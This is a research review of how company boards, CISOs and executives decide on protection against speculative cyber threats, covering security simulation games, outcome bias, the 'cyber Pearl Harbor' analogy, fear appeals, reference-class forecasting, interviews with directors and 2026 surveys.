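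At the start of each year, players could put up to 5 per cent of the IT budget into each of three capabilities: prevention, detection and response. This spending earned no profit, and the capabilities built up gradually. Unprotected systems became vulnerable over months, and an attack then damaged some of them. Damaged systems stayed that way until the company found and repaired them, so a player who bought only prevention could not recover from an attack.

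The first few damaged systems reduced profit the most. If A of the company's 100 systems were damaged, profit fell by a share of √(A/100), so four damaged systems cut profit by 20 per cent and 25 cut it by half. Players who invested early therefore earned less at first and usually more later, while for those who waited for an attack, protection took too long to build.

Every run of the game contained five attacks. On the first level, the attacks came at fixed times with fixed severity, so players could learn the pattern by replaying. On the second, timing and severity were random, but the total severity was the same. Players had ten minutes on each level and could restart as often as they liked. Together they completed 1,479 runs.

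The professionals did not earn significantly more than the students on either level. Their experience had not led them to invest earlier, even when the attacks followed a fixed pattern. They did reach similar best scores in fewer runs, typically nine on the first level compared with the students' 12.

Jalali and colleagues also report that the professionals were better at learning from repeated play, but the evidence for this is weak. They correlated the number of runs a player completed with that player's best score:

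| | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Random attacks | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The paper marks only the professionals' correlations as statistically significant, although the students' are slightly higher. With 29 students, a correlation of 0.39 would normally be significant by the same test. The measure is also flawed, because the best of 12 attempts tends to beat the best of six even if a player learns nothing.

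The professionals who improved fastest against fixed attacks were among the slowest to improve when the attacks became random. Jalali and colleagues think these players had tuned their spending to one pattern and could not adapt. They may instead have already learned most of what there was to learn from the game. If the first explanation is right, managers may struggle to prepare for threats that have not yet appeared, because their habits come from past attacks.

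In *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development*, an earlier version of the paper, Jalali (2017) acknowledges that the experiment did not measure players' tolerance for risk or include business leaders from outside security. Most directors are business leaders from outside security.

### Security teams and board members

A larger study, *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues, 2021), included some company leaders. It analysed 208 sessions of a tabletop game with 948 players. A national public organisation in Britain ran the sessions over 16 months at companies, workshops and conferences. Teams defended a small hydroelectric company over four rounds, with $100,000 of game money in each. They chose from options such as firewalls, staff training, cameras and an audit of the company's systems. The attacks followed a script and depended on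 what a team had not bought.

About 30 per cent of all teams went bankrupt. Among the 44 teams with at least one board-level player, the figure was 38 per cent. With so few teams, that difference could easily be chance, and the true rate for such teams could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 52 per cent. "Board-level" covered executives and CISOs as well as directors. Only one team consisted entirely of board-level players (it went bankrupt), so the study provides very little evidence of how a real board would play.

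No other background gave a team a clear advantage. Of the 35 teams made up only of security specialists, 20 per cent went bankrupt, which was not significantly different from the average. Teams with mixed expertise did not do measurably better either.

Shreeve and colleagues could examine the reasoning of only eight teams, all of them security specialists, because the other teams were not recorded or their recordings were too noisy. Most of the eight bought firewalls early without discussing what the firewalls would protect. Only one used a systematic method to work out who might attack and how. Several dismissed the game's threat assessment and then suffered attacks it had described. One team focused so much on unencrypted data that it neglected other weaknesses and went bankrupt.

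Most of the 208 teams had not bought cameras for the power plant by the end of the second round, and suffered a break-in there. Many then bought cameras in the third round, which is an example of the wait-and-see strategy. One of the recorded teams ignored the break-in. An intruder returned to collect a device that had been recording keystrokes, and the resulting data breach bankrupted the company.

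### Judging decisions by their results

One specialist team justified buying firewalls by imagining what their boss would say if an attack came and they had no firewalls. People who expect others to judge them by results have a reason to buy protection that everyone recognises, whether or not it is the best.

Managers who expect to be judged by results are probably right. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) report five studies in which students judged other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients, and the patient recovered in one version and died in another. Students rated the reasoning behind such decisions more highly when the result was good, even though they knew everything the decision-maker had known and agreed, when asked, that the result should not count.

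If a threat has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within five years, people who judge the decision by its result, a tendency called outcome bias, will favour leaders who refused to prepare in nine cases out of ten. If the threat does arrive, the same refusal may look reckless, even if it was reasonable at the time. A board can limit the bias by recording its estimates and reasons when it decides, so that later critics can judge the decision on what the directors knew.

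In their studies of gambles, Baron and Hershey found that students also judged a choice more favorably when they knew the rejected option would have turned out badly. Because of the preparedness paradox, a company that has prepared successfully rarely sees what would have happened if it had not prepared.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also overrate a bad plan. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) had four models choose defences on a limited budget, using maps of the routes an attacker could take. The models' choices were close to the mathematical optimum on small maps but clearly worse than it on larger ones. The models then scored a set of plans from 1 to 6. A deliberately poor plan averaged 1.76 when anonymous and 3.44 when labelled "optimal". In 26 per cent of comparisons, the poor plan with that label scored higher than the true optimum had without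 a label. The optimum depends on assumed figures for how well each defence works. The models, which included ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are also older than the best available in late 2026. A board that uses such a system to compare proposals should at least remove names and labels that praise them.

### What games and small stakes can show about boards

The two descriptions of the vaccine differed only in wording, so the wording must have changed people's answers. Records of real board decisions can rarely show such an effect, because companies that receive different advice usually differ in other ways too. Experiments on analogies and fear appeals also avoid this problem.

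The security games are also evidence against assuming that a CISO will invest early just because of 15 years in the job. But neither game shows that experience is worthless at work, where a professional knows the company's systems, suppliers and staff. Players can't use most of that knowledge when the company is imaginary.

The split between people who ignore a rare loss and people who overpay to avoid it appeared at $4, at $40 and in the experiment with large stakes, which weakens the objection that stakes in these experiments are low. Still, no experimenter can threaten participants with the collapse of their employer or the end of their careers, and those prospects could make directors more careful or more defensive.

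Boards also have more time than players in the simulation, who had only ten minutes on each level. Shreeve and colleagues criticise this as too little for reflection. Teams in their own study usually took 60 to 90 minutes, and experts still had no clear advantage. Boards have months and can hire advisers, but Jalali and colleagues expect people to handle delays even worse in real companies, which are far more complicated than the game.

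A more serious limitation of both games as evidence about speculative threats is that attacks were built into them. Early protection was therefore usually worthwhile, and players never had to decide whether the danger was real. The games can reveal people who prepare too late, but hardly anyone who spends heavily on a threat that never comes. A closer test would have no attack in most runs, still charge players for protection, and leave them unsure whether an attack was possible at all.

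## How analogies and precedents persuade, and when they improve judgement

A CISO who has no record of a threat to show the board can still compare it with something that happened elsewhere. A good comparison is easy to understand and remember, and when nobody has figures, it may determine whether directors believe the danger is real.

### How an analogy works as an argument

Someone who argues from analogy matches the features of a known case to those of a new one and infers that the new case will turn out the same way. Suppose a CISO tells the directors of a supermarket chain that criminals shut down a hospital by breaking into the company that remotely maintained its cooling systems. The same company maintains the chain's refrigerators, so the CISO infers that criminals could shut down the chain too.

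The inference holds only if the two cases share the features that caused the outcome. The shared maintenance company matters more than the fact that both organisations employ 5,000 people, which is irrelevant, because criminals could use the company to get into both. One causal difference can also outweigh many similarities. If the hospital let the maintenance software reach all its systems, while the chain confines it to the refrigerators, intruders could spoil a great deal of the chain's food but could not stop its tills.

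In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure-mapping theory, which describes an analogy as a match between the relations among things rather than between the things themselves. A door key and a password look nothing alike, but each keeps strangers away from something valuable, and each fails if a stranger copies it. An analogy can therefore be sound even if it looks odd, and surface resemblance can make an unsound one convincing.

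People also use analogies to explain. Axelrod and Forster (2016) found 881 historical analogies in newspaper articles and compared their role with that of analogies in foreign policy decisions. Someone arguing for a policy needs a past case whose causes are as close as possible to the present ones, so that similar actions will probably have similar results. Journalists draw on a much wider range of history because they are often helping readers understand only a few features of a new situation. An executive can go wrong by using an explanatory comparison to justify a budget. Comparing a computer worm with influenza explains how the worm spreads, but gives no reason to expect it to reach a third of all companies.

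### Where "cyber Pearl Harbor" fits and where it fails

The best-known analogy in computer security compares a major cyberattack to Japan's 1941 attack on the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. Lawson, Yeo and colleagues (2016) trace it to 1991, when Winn Schwartau, a security expert and novelist, warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, gave the most famous version in 2012, when he spoke of a "cyber Pearl Harbor".

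*Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traces its title phrase through American debate from 1991 to 2016. Throughout this period, the phrase usually meant a cyberattack that would do catastrophic physical damage to critical infrastructure, such as the power supply. Government officials did the most to sustain the warning, and news media repeated it uncritically. The officials often were vague about who would attack and offered little evidence.

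Some officials applied the phrase even more broadly. Lawson and colleagues note that in 2015 Admiral Michael Rogers, the head of the National Security Agency, used it to describe the 2014 hack of the film company Sony Pictures. Listeners cannot tell what to prepare for if the same phrase can mean either a national blackout or the hacking of a film studio.

The usual argument is that America suffered a crippling attack without warning in 1941, that its computer networks are as exposed now as its ships were then, and that it must therefore prepare before a similar attack happens. In a chapter of Goldman and Arquilla's *Cyber Analogies* (2014), a collection prepared for US Cyber Command, the political scientist James Wirtz checks this comparison against the history. He considers a cyber attack by a hostile state at the start of a war. The first four rows of the table draw mainly on his account.

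| | Pearl Harbor | A large cyber attack on the United States | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's motive | A weaker country hoped to keep a stronger one out of the way while it seized territory | A weaker state might have the same hope, but a criminal gang wants money | Good for some states, poor for criminals |
| Warning | Relations had been getting worse for a long time, and the US Navy had studied such a strike in war games | A political crisis would probably come first, but technical signs might appear only days or seconds ahead | Good for political warning, poor for technical |
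| Response to warning | Commanders guarded against sabotage, which left the base more exposed to air attack | Defenders may prepare for the wrong kind of attack | Good |
| Damage | Bombs and torpedoes killed about 2,400 people | The effects would probably be temporary and confined to one region, with few deaths | Poor |
| Attacker's identity | Obvious the same day | Investigators may need months | Often poor |
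| Defender | The armed forces | Often a private company | Poor |

The row on responses supports a different lesson from the popular one. The Americans in Hawaii had received warnings of war, and their precautions made things worse. A board that drew this lesson would spend less effort on raising the alarm and more on checking that its planned response suits the attack it fears. Wirtz concludes that the United States should make surprise attacks less tempting, for example by practising how to fight when its networks fail, so that an attacker would expect to gain little from disabling them.

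The popular version also focuses attention on the defender's weakness rather than the attacker's problems. The CyberWire's *Bye bye, cyber Pearl Harbor* accepts that a damaging attack could come as a surprise, but points out that any serious attacker has obstacles to overcome and strategic aims to serve. A supermarket's directors might ask what a hostile government would gain by stopping their tills. It might want to cause panic during a war, for example, but the directors could not learn that from the analogy.

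### What reminders and fear do to an audience

Even trivial reminders of a past event can change the advice people give. In an experiment in Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), students recommended how the United States should respond to an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. One version of the crisis contained incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. The other contained reminders of the Vietnam War, such as refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during much of that war.

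None of these details was relevant to what the country should do, but students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful response. The two groups did not differ in how closely they thought the crisis resembled either war, which suggests that the reminders influenced the students without their noticing. Asking directors whether an analogy has swayed them may therefore reveal little. A board paper that sets an imaginary attack on a clear September morning will remind many readers of the 2001 attacks on New York and Washington, although the date is irrelevant to how likely the attack is.

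"Cyber Pearl Harbor" also works through fear. Psychologists call a message a fear appeal if it warns people that something bad will happen unless they do as it recommends. Lawson and colleagues describe a standard model in which such a message has four parts:

- Severity: the harm would be serious.
- Susceptibility: it could happen to the listener.
- Response efficacy: the recommended action would work.
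- Self-efficacy: the listener is able to carry it out.

According to this model, people who believe all four try to reduce the danger, while those who believe only in the danger try to reduce their fear, for example by refusing to think about the danger.

Lawson and colleagues looked for this pattern in reactions to *American Blackout*, a 2013 television drama in which a cyber attack cuts off America's electricity for ten days. They collected 16,501 tweets with the programme's hashtag from the night of the broadcast and about 12 hours afterwards, and two people coded a random tenth of them (1,649 tweets). Of these, 36 per cent expressed a sense of being at risk and 26 per cent described the threat as severe. Only 20 per cent mentioned any response, and 99 per cent said nothing about the writer's own ability to cope. None mentioned anything individuals could do to prevent such an attack.

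About one in six tweets expressed fatalism or a wish to avoid the subject, and tweets that mentioned the danger were more likely to do so. Lawson and colleagues conclude that frightening scenarios can be counterproductive when they include no effective response.

This is weak evidence that fear causes fatalism. The study was not an experiment and had no comparison group that saw a calmer programme or one with practical advice. People who already felt helpless may have been more likely to tweet about the danger. About 70 per cent of the tweets were copies or light edits of other people's, so one popular joke about not surviving could be counted many times. The study also can't show from tweets sent that night whether people prepared afterwards, for example by buying batteries the next day.

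Appeals to fear look better in controlled studies. Wilson, Albarracín and colleagues pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people, each with a comparison group. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 61st percentile. The messages worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action was effective, and the researchers found no conditions in which they backfired.

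The pooled studies contradict the idea that too much fear generally backfires, but they support the advice to tell people what they can do. Most of this research concerns individuals and their health, so it cannot establish how boards react. *Cyber security fear appeals*, by Renaud and Dupuis, found that researchers disagree about whether these messages help even with ordinary computer users, and that experimental designs vary widely.

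Showing that a protection would work is especially hard when the threat is speculative, because no one has seen it withstand a real attack. A CISO can at least report how the protection performed in a test, how long installation would take and what the company could do in the meantime.

### Did the analogy distract its audience or help it?

Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election relied on stolen and leaked emails, not damaged power stations. Lawson and Middleton argue in C4ISRNET, a defence news site, that years of worry about catastrophe had made threats of this kind harder to see. They quote James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, as saying that defending infrastructure had created a "cyber Maginot Line". The original Maginot Line was a chain of French forts that the German army largely went around in 1940.

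The main defence of the analogy is that it got people to act. Lawson conceded much of this in an earlier essay, *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, which otherwise criticises such scenarios. Advocates of better security used them out of frustration at being ignored, and the tactic seemed to have worked. The White House appointed a "cybersecurity czar", the military created US Cyber Command, and Congress considered several bills. The new institutions brought budgets and staff. Lawson and Middleton also accept that the security of critical infrastructure is a real concern, so the warnings were not about an imaginary problem.

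Goldman and Arquilla defend analogies on the broader grounds that people learn more easily when they can connect a new idea to something familiar, and that senior officials have little time to master a technical subject. A director who would not read 40 pages on network design may remember a story about ships lined up in a harbour.

It is hard to establish whether the phrase led to action or discouraged it. The new institutions also followed large attacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, which might have prompted officials to act even without the analogy. By 2016 Lawson and colleagues were arguing that frightening rhetoric might help explain why the government had done so little, almost the opposite of the earlier essay's claim.

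The charge that warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor distracted officials has a similar weakness. They might have missed the 2016 election operation anyway, and a critic who judges the warnings by what happened that year risks outcome bias. If attackers had blacked out Chicago instead, the same warnings would look wise. What officials knew beforehand is better evidence for the charge. In 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, twice told Congress that "Cyber Armageddon" scenarios did not reflect the real threats. Intelligence officials were more worried about persistent lower-level attacks, such as the theft of company secrets and personal information. That testimony gave readers reason at the time to doubt that infrastructure deserved most of the attention.

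A company faces the same trade-off when its CISO uses a dramatic comparison to get the board's attention. The board may approve the money but tie it to that scenario. If the CISO wants offline backups, which would help after many kinds of attack, a comparison to one spectacular attack could lead the board to buy a narrower measure instead.

### Comparing cases instead of recalling one

Experiments on training suggest that people learn more from two cases when they compare them. In 2000 Leigh Thompson, Dedre Gentner and Jeffrey Loewenstein gave management students two cases that illustrated the same negotiating strategy. Some students compared the cases to find the common principle, while others considered each case separately. All of them then negotiated face to face in a situation where the strategy would help. Those who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use it.

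*Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 2003) repeated the exercise with teams, which did about as well as individuals. Teams that compared the two cases were again more likely to apply the lesson, while analysing the cases separately was no better than having no training. A board that discusses one company's disaster in March and another's in September may therefore never notice what the two had in common.

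Comparing examples also helps people remember useful precedents. People usually remember past events that look like the present one, and overlook events that worked the same way but looked different. *Reviving Inert Knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) reports five experiments, some using memories from people's own lives, in which people were more likely to recall cases with the same underlying structure if they compared two examples at the time of recall. A CISO could therefore ask executives to compare two unrelated incidents, such as a supplier's bankruptcy and a power cut at a data centre, and say why both stopped the business, and then ask what a new threat reminds them of.

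But comparing cases makes a lesson easier to apply whether or not the lesson is right. The researchers knew that the strategy they were teaching the negotiation students would work, whereas a board does not know in advance that the lesson it draws from its cases is correct. Directors will learn to heed warnings if an advocate picks two disasters in which companies ignored one, and to ignore warnings if the advocate's opponent picks two false alarms.

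Leaders can guard against selective examples by gathering many past cases and checking how they turned out on average. Forecasters call this set of cases a reference class, and a forecast based on it the outside view. The inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case at hand. *Outside view*, on the reasoning website LessWrong, gives the example of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished, on average, one day before it. They would have made a better forecast by ignoring their plans and looking at when they had finished earlier essays.

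In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested the use of reference classes in business decisions. Their first study concerned private equity, the business of buying companies and later selling them. Forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies the decision-maker already knew.

An experiment at a private-equity firm shows how far the two views can diverge. According to McKinsey, the consulting firm, staff forecast an investment they were working on by tracing its main steps from beginning to end. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, citing David Epstein's book *Range*, reports that professionals in such a study expected their own deals to return 50 per cent more than strikingly similar outside deals. If they expected 20 per cent from the outside deals, for example, they expected 30 per cent from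 their own. The gap shows that the professionals were inconsistent, but it does not by itself show which forecast was more accurate.

The second study by Lovallo and colleagues predicted how much money films would make. Dan Lovallo explains in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'* that people saw only a poster and a description of a line or two, and the researchers obtained ratings of how similar each new film was to 40 others. The forecast then gave more weight to the takings of the most similar films. In a simplified version with three past films, suppose that they earned $100 million, $40 million and $10 million, and that people rate their similarity to the new film at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The weighted forecast is

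(0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.1 × 10) / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1) = $72 million

whereas the plain average is $50 million. This approach predicted takings better than regression models, which estimate a general relationship between a film's features and its takings. Lovallo recalls expecting to get rich from it.

The method could help a security team that has dozens of past incidents but can't agree which are relevant. Several people could rate each incident's similarity to the new threat before learning how much damage the incident did. But the method may work less well for cyber attacks than for films. A film's poster may be an unusually good guide to its sales because it helps persuade people to buy tickets. The surface features of a cyber attack, such as the attacker's nationality or the victim's industry, may have much less to do with how much damage it does.

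### Neustadt and May's procedure

Most boards facing a speculative threat will have only two or three rough precedents. The Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Ernest May designed a procedure for that situation in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book about how officials use history. They wanted decision-makers to work through the procedure before debating what to do.

The group begins with the present situation and sorts what it believes into what is known, what is unclear and what it merely presumes. It then takes each past case that anyone has mentioned, or that is likely to be in people's minds, and lists how it resembles the present and how it differs. In the supermarket example, the lists might look like this:

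- **Known:** the chain uses the same maintenance company as the hospital, and criminals got into the hospital through that company.
- **Unclear:** whether an intruder could get from the refrigerators to the tills.
- **Presumed:** criminals would consider a supermarket worth the trouble.
- **Likenesses:** both organisations depend on the same supplier, and both lose money quickly when their systems stop.
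- **Differences:** the hospital gave the software access to everything, and danger to patients put it under more pressure to pay a ransom.

The lists show the board what to find out next. For example, an engineer can test whether the refrigeration network connects to the tills, and the answer will help the board more than discussing the hospital for another hour.

Neustadt and May borrowed a question from Russell Alexander, a doctor on the committee that considered vaccination against swine flu in 1976, when officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. Alexander asked what new information would make the committee change its mind. If a board answers this question before it spends anything, it has a record of what would count as a false alarm. Neustadt and May also borrowed advice from Avram Goldberg, the head of a supermarket chain, who preferred to ask managers for the story behind a problem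 rather than what the problem was. Telling the story in order makes it harder to leave out inconvenient events.

Writing down how a past case differs from the present one is especially useful when the analogy is already popular. For example, advocates of replacing today's encryption often cite the year 2000 computer repairs, but those repairs had a fixed deadline, while there is no fixed date for the arrival of a powerful quantum computer.

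Neustadt and May supported their procedure with case histories, mostly of American presidents and their advisers, rather than a controlled trial. They knew how each episode had ended, so hindsight may have influenced which omissions they thought important. The procedure also gives a board no way to weigh the items. An analogy with five likenesses and one difference can still be weak if the difference is what matters, so the board still has to judge whether each item would change the outcome.

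### When no close precedent exists

Forecasters disagree about whether the outside view still works for something that has never happened. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2007 that most ways of overcoming bias amount to letting an outside view overrule an inside one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, replied in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) with an imaginary dialogue in which Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep. His opponent, Phaecrinon, asks why death is not more like a candle burning out, since a candle does not relight itself.

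Phaecrinon accepts the outside view for tasks that people have done many times, such as writing textbooks or Christmas shopping, because the process hardly changes and people are reliably too optimistic about it. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a new process with different causes. Two people who each choose a different reference class have no way to settle which resemblance matters. If they argue instead about how the process works, they may at least find something to test. Engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt by calculating how the spacecraft's parts would behave, since they had no earlier crewed landings to average.

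Plato's side of the argument, that we should judge new cases by comparing them with similar ones, is stronger than his views on death. Managers of late software projects believe that their own project is different from the others, and if a rule allows exceptions for special cases, everyone will be tempted to claim one. Engineers have earned trust in their detailed calculations through a long record of success, but people who predict unfamiliar events mostly have no such record. An estimate based on poorly matched cases may still be the best one available. Two people who agree about how something new works may also be making the same mistake.

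The choice of reference class can greatly change an estimate. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability even for an event that has never happened. Under the rule, if an event has occurred s times in n trials, the chance that it will occur in the next one is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that the chance stays constant and that, before the first trial, every possible value of it was equally likely.

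Suppose an analyst in 2016 counted 25 years in which America had been warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor and none had happened. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/27, or about 3.7 per cent, for an attack the following year. If the analyst instead counted 40 similar countries over the same 25 years, also without such an attack, the rule would give 1/1,002, or about 0.1 per cent per country. Both reference classes are reasonable, but the first estimate is about 37 times the second. Neither estimate allows for attackers who have just acquired a new capability.

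A board can reduce the dispute by dividing the decision into parts. One reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue did this for AI, suggesting that the outside view is suited to predicting how much progress a small team will make, but not how powerful AI can become. A speculative attack may have no close precedent, in which case the board has to rely mainly on evidence about how it would work. The protection usually does have precedents, because companies have replaced software and rebuilt networks many times.

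In *The outside view*, Collins describes how the researcher Bent Flyvbjerg catalogued planning mistakes in large projects, including computer systems, and how people underestimate time and cost even when they know that most similar projects ran late or over budget. If similar projects have typically taken 50% longer than planned, a company that plans to replace its encryption in eight years should expect to need 12. If it starts two years before the threat arrives, it will be exposed for ten years instead of six.

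## What directors and executives say about their own decisions

Researchers can rarely watch boards make decisions, so they ask directors, executives and security managers to describe their decisions afterwards. Most of the questions have been about cyber security in general. The answers are relevant to speculative threats mainly because they show what leaders pay attention to and remember.

### Budgets and unasked questions

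In the first half of 2021, Opdenbusch and colleagues spoke to 18 participants: six executives, four non-executive directors, five CISOs and three consultants. One CISO said the board always asked whether it was providing enough money. Another had to tell directors that the security team needed less money and more challenging questions.

Directors have little time to consider security. One non-executive director reported having 16 hours a year to oversee an entire company. Another imagined security getting two minutes, enough for a chart showing which measures had gone up or down and what it would cost to correct them. A threat that has not yet appeared would not change any of those measures.

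Opdenbusch and colleagues conclude that embarrassment often keeps directors from asking questions that might reveal how little they know about technology, which leaves CISOs and the executives above them to choose what the board hears. One executive said the best question most boards ask is whether the company has had a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. A board like that is unlikely to ask about a speculative threat unless the CISO raises it.

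The evidence for embarrassment is weaker than the evidence about budgets. Only four of the 18 said that embarrassment keeps directors quiet, and the remarks the paper quotes are about directors in general, not the speaker's own silence. People seldom admit to keeping quiet out of fear, so the explanation may still be right. But short meetings and trust in the CISO would also lead directors to ask few questions.

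The participants probably took security more seriously than most leaders do, because the researchers found the first of them through a programme co-funded by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and about a third of the people they approached declined or did not reply. More recent figures suggest that superficial discussion is still common. Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a survey in which 95 per cent of CISOs briefed their boards regularly, but many of these briefings focused more on compliance than strategy.

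### Why peer benchmarks and remembered breaches mislead

Seven of the 18 participants said boards receive or want comparisons with other organisations. One CISO said "the board will love" a figure that compares the company with its competitors. Such comparisons are reasonable for familiar attacks, because competitors face the same criminals and a company that lags far behind them is probably an easier target.

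When no competitor has encountered a threat, all of them report zero incidents, whether the danger is growing or imaginary. Comparing competitors' spending is not much more useful, because they may be basing their decisions on one another's. If ten retailers each plan to start replacing their encryption once three others have started, none of them will start, and all ten will look average. Directors who stay close to the average are also safer from blame, since they can say that everyone made the same mistake. Benchmarks become more useful once a few companies have begun, because others can then see how long the work takes.

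About six years after the 2015 data breach at TalkTalk, a British telecoms company, five participants brought it up unprompted. One executive cited it to explain why a board should shield its chief executive, who otherwise has to face politicians and reporters instead of managing the incident. Opdenbusch and colleagues suggest that the example also reflects directors' own fear of exposure.

TalkTalk is a vivid example of data loss, the harm that participants mainly wanted to prevent, especially when the data was personal. The researchers attribute this priority to regulation and the fear of fines. A board with TalkTalk in mind may readily pay to protect customer records but give little thought to an attack that halts its factories or forges its digital signatures. A past breach also has known details, such as how the intruders got in and what the clean-up cost, so a proposal to prevent a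 repeat will look better researched than one about a new threat, even if the new threat is more dangerous.

### How security managers win their budgets

Moore, Dynes and Chang interviewed 40 executives for *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2015). Most were chief information security officers (CISOs) at large organisations, and 31 were in the United States. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and found most of the participants. Of those interviewed, 88 per cent said their security budget had risen. Most attributed the increase to recent breaches in the news, especially the one at Anthem, an American health insurer. One CISO had never been refused money and put this partly down to "hype".

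Managers at companies without recent trouble had a harder time getting support. Five of the 40 felt senior management gave them too little, and their companies saw no need to do more than regulators required. In two interviews from one country outside the United States, the attitude was that security could wait until an attack hit someone they knew.

Very few of the executives calculated a financial return on security spending. One refused to tell the board that there was "a 20% chance of a $20 million breach" over five years, because he did not think the argument would persuade executives. A retail CISO made such calculations for stolen credit-card records, where a possible $2 million fine gave him a figure to start from, but he did not think they made sense for encryption.

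Most chief information security officers (CISOs) relied on industry practice and on frameworks, which are structured lists of risks and protections. They ranked past attacks on their own company third among the ways they set priorities. Frameworks helped them explain a plan to executives but did not necessarily determine the plan. One security team often ignored the ten highest risks in its framework and worked on the eleventh, which it considered the most important. A speculative threat's place on such a list may therefore matter less than whether the security team already believes in the threat.

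The reluctance to talk about percentages fits an older finding. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (James March and Zur Shapira, 1987), which drew on earlier interviews and questionnaires, reported that managers paid more attention to how much they could lose than to the probability of losing it, and resisted reducing risk to a single number. Managers also believed they could control risks through skill, and saw this as the difference between taking a risk and gambling.

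This could help a CISO who has a credible account of an enormous loss but no estimate of its probability. But March and Shapira also observed that people tend to ignore very unlikely events, however serious the consequences. If both observations hold, the size of the loss has little effect until a threat seems possible, and then matters a great deal. The insurance experiments found a similar split.

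Demonstrating a threat can make it seem possible. A government CISO told Moore and colleagues that he got funding outside the usual three-year budget cycle by finding weaknesses in his agency's own systems and showing them to senior managers. A demonstration can only partly substitute for a past attack, because it shows that an attack would work but not that anyone intends to carry it out.

Another CISO, at a financial company, stayed away from meetings of his peers because he did not want their thinking to limit his own. His team divided attacks into stages and found that intruders had almost endless ways to get in but far fewer options once inside. A data thief, for example, has to get the data out. The team concentrated first on the later stages, where a defence could stop intruders even if nobody had foreseen how they would get in. The CISO and the head of IT explained the plan to the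 chief executive and got three years' funding. This is one man's account of his own success, but it shows that a CISO can win a budget by explaining how attacks work, without citing what competitors have done.

The main constraint was often something other than money. About 40 per cent of participants had met some resistance to their requests, often because senior managers doubted that the security team could carry out so many projects. Several CISOs had trouble hiring. Delays were worse in government, where a federal CISO who spotted a threat in 2014 would have had to put the protection in the purchasing plan for 2017. In cases like these, there is still a delay after the budget is approved.

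### What changed after 11 September 2001

*Mastering Catastrophic Risk* (2018), by the Wharton School professors Kunreuther and Useem, draws on interviews with directors, executives and managers at more than 100 large American companies in the S&P 500. The professors received funding from Travelers, an insurer. The book describes leaders who treat a disaster as below their "threshold of concern" if it seems unlikely enough, and stop thinking about it.

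Kunreuther told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication, that companies had put very little emphasis on unlikely events before the 11 September 2001 attacks. Interviewees described those attacks as a wake-up call, along with major hurricanes, the financial crisis of 2008–2009 and the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan. Boards that had seldom discussed catastrophic risk began asking managers about their worst cases and how much risk the company would accept.

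Many of these companies had not suffered the disasters themselves. Their leaders could evidently learn from harm to organisations quite unlike their own, although the emphasis on peer benchmarks would suggest otherwise. The interviews show that disasters widened leaders' attention. But every event on the list had already happened to somebody, so the interviews do not show leaders preparing for a danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

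Companies that pay attention to more risks still do not always anticipate the next one. They learned a valuable lesson about depending too heavily on single suppliers, but only after the Japanese disaster and floods in Thailand kept parts from arriving. Kunreuther and Useem warn against "fighting the last war" and advise companies to imagine a broad range of future events when they review a past one.

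Their best example is Morgan Stanley, a bank with offices in the South Tower of the World Trade Center. After a bomb exploded in the centre's basement in 1993, the bank's head of corporate security, Rick Rescorla, insisted on a full evacuation drill every year. When an aircraft hit the North Tower in 2001, he ordered everyone out. Almost all of the bank's roughly 4,000 people escaped, but Rescorla died after going back to check the building.

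Terrorists had already attacked the same buildings, so the bank had a precedent for an attack, though not for the method. The drills worked because people leave a tower in much the same way whether the danger is a bomb, a fire or an aircraft. An executive who had asked for money to guard against hijacked airliners in 1994 would probably have had a much harder time getting it. The case also comes from people who were looking for good examples, and few authors write about drills that saved nobody because the company never had to evacuate.

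Kunreuther and Useem also suggest restating a yearly risk as the risk over 30 years, as Slovic and colleagues did in the laboratory, but a speculative threat has no reliable yearly figure to convert. They also suggest linking executives' pay to several years of performance, which could help if the threat arrives within those years. The list of 15 steps includes buying insurance. Travelers, the sponsor, sells insurance, but Kunreuther says it gave the researchers complete freedom.

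### What the 2026 surveys add

PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights*, published in October 2026, is the largest of the recent surveys. The accounting and consulting firm questioned 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries between May and July. Half of the security leaders listed attacks on AI systems among the threats they were least prepared for, while 33 per cent listed ransomware. Quantum computing ranked seventh overall but fourth among chief information security officers, and 49 per cent of organisations had not begun to protect themselves against it.

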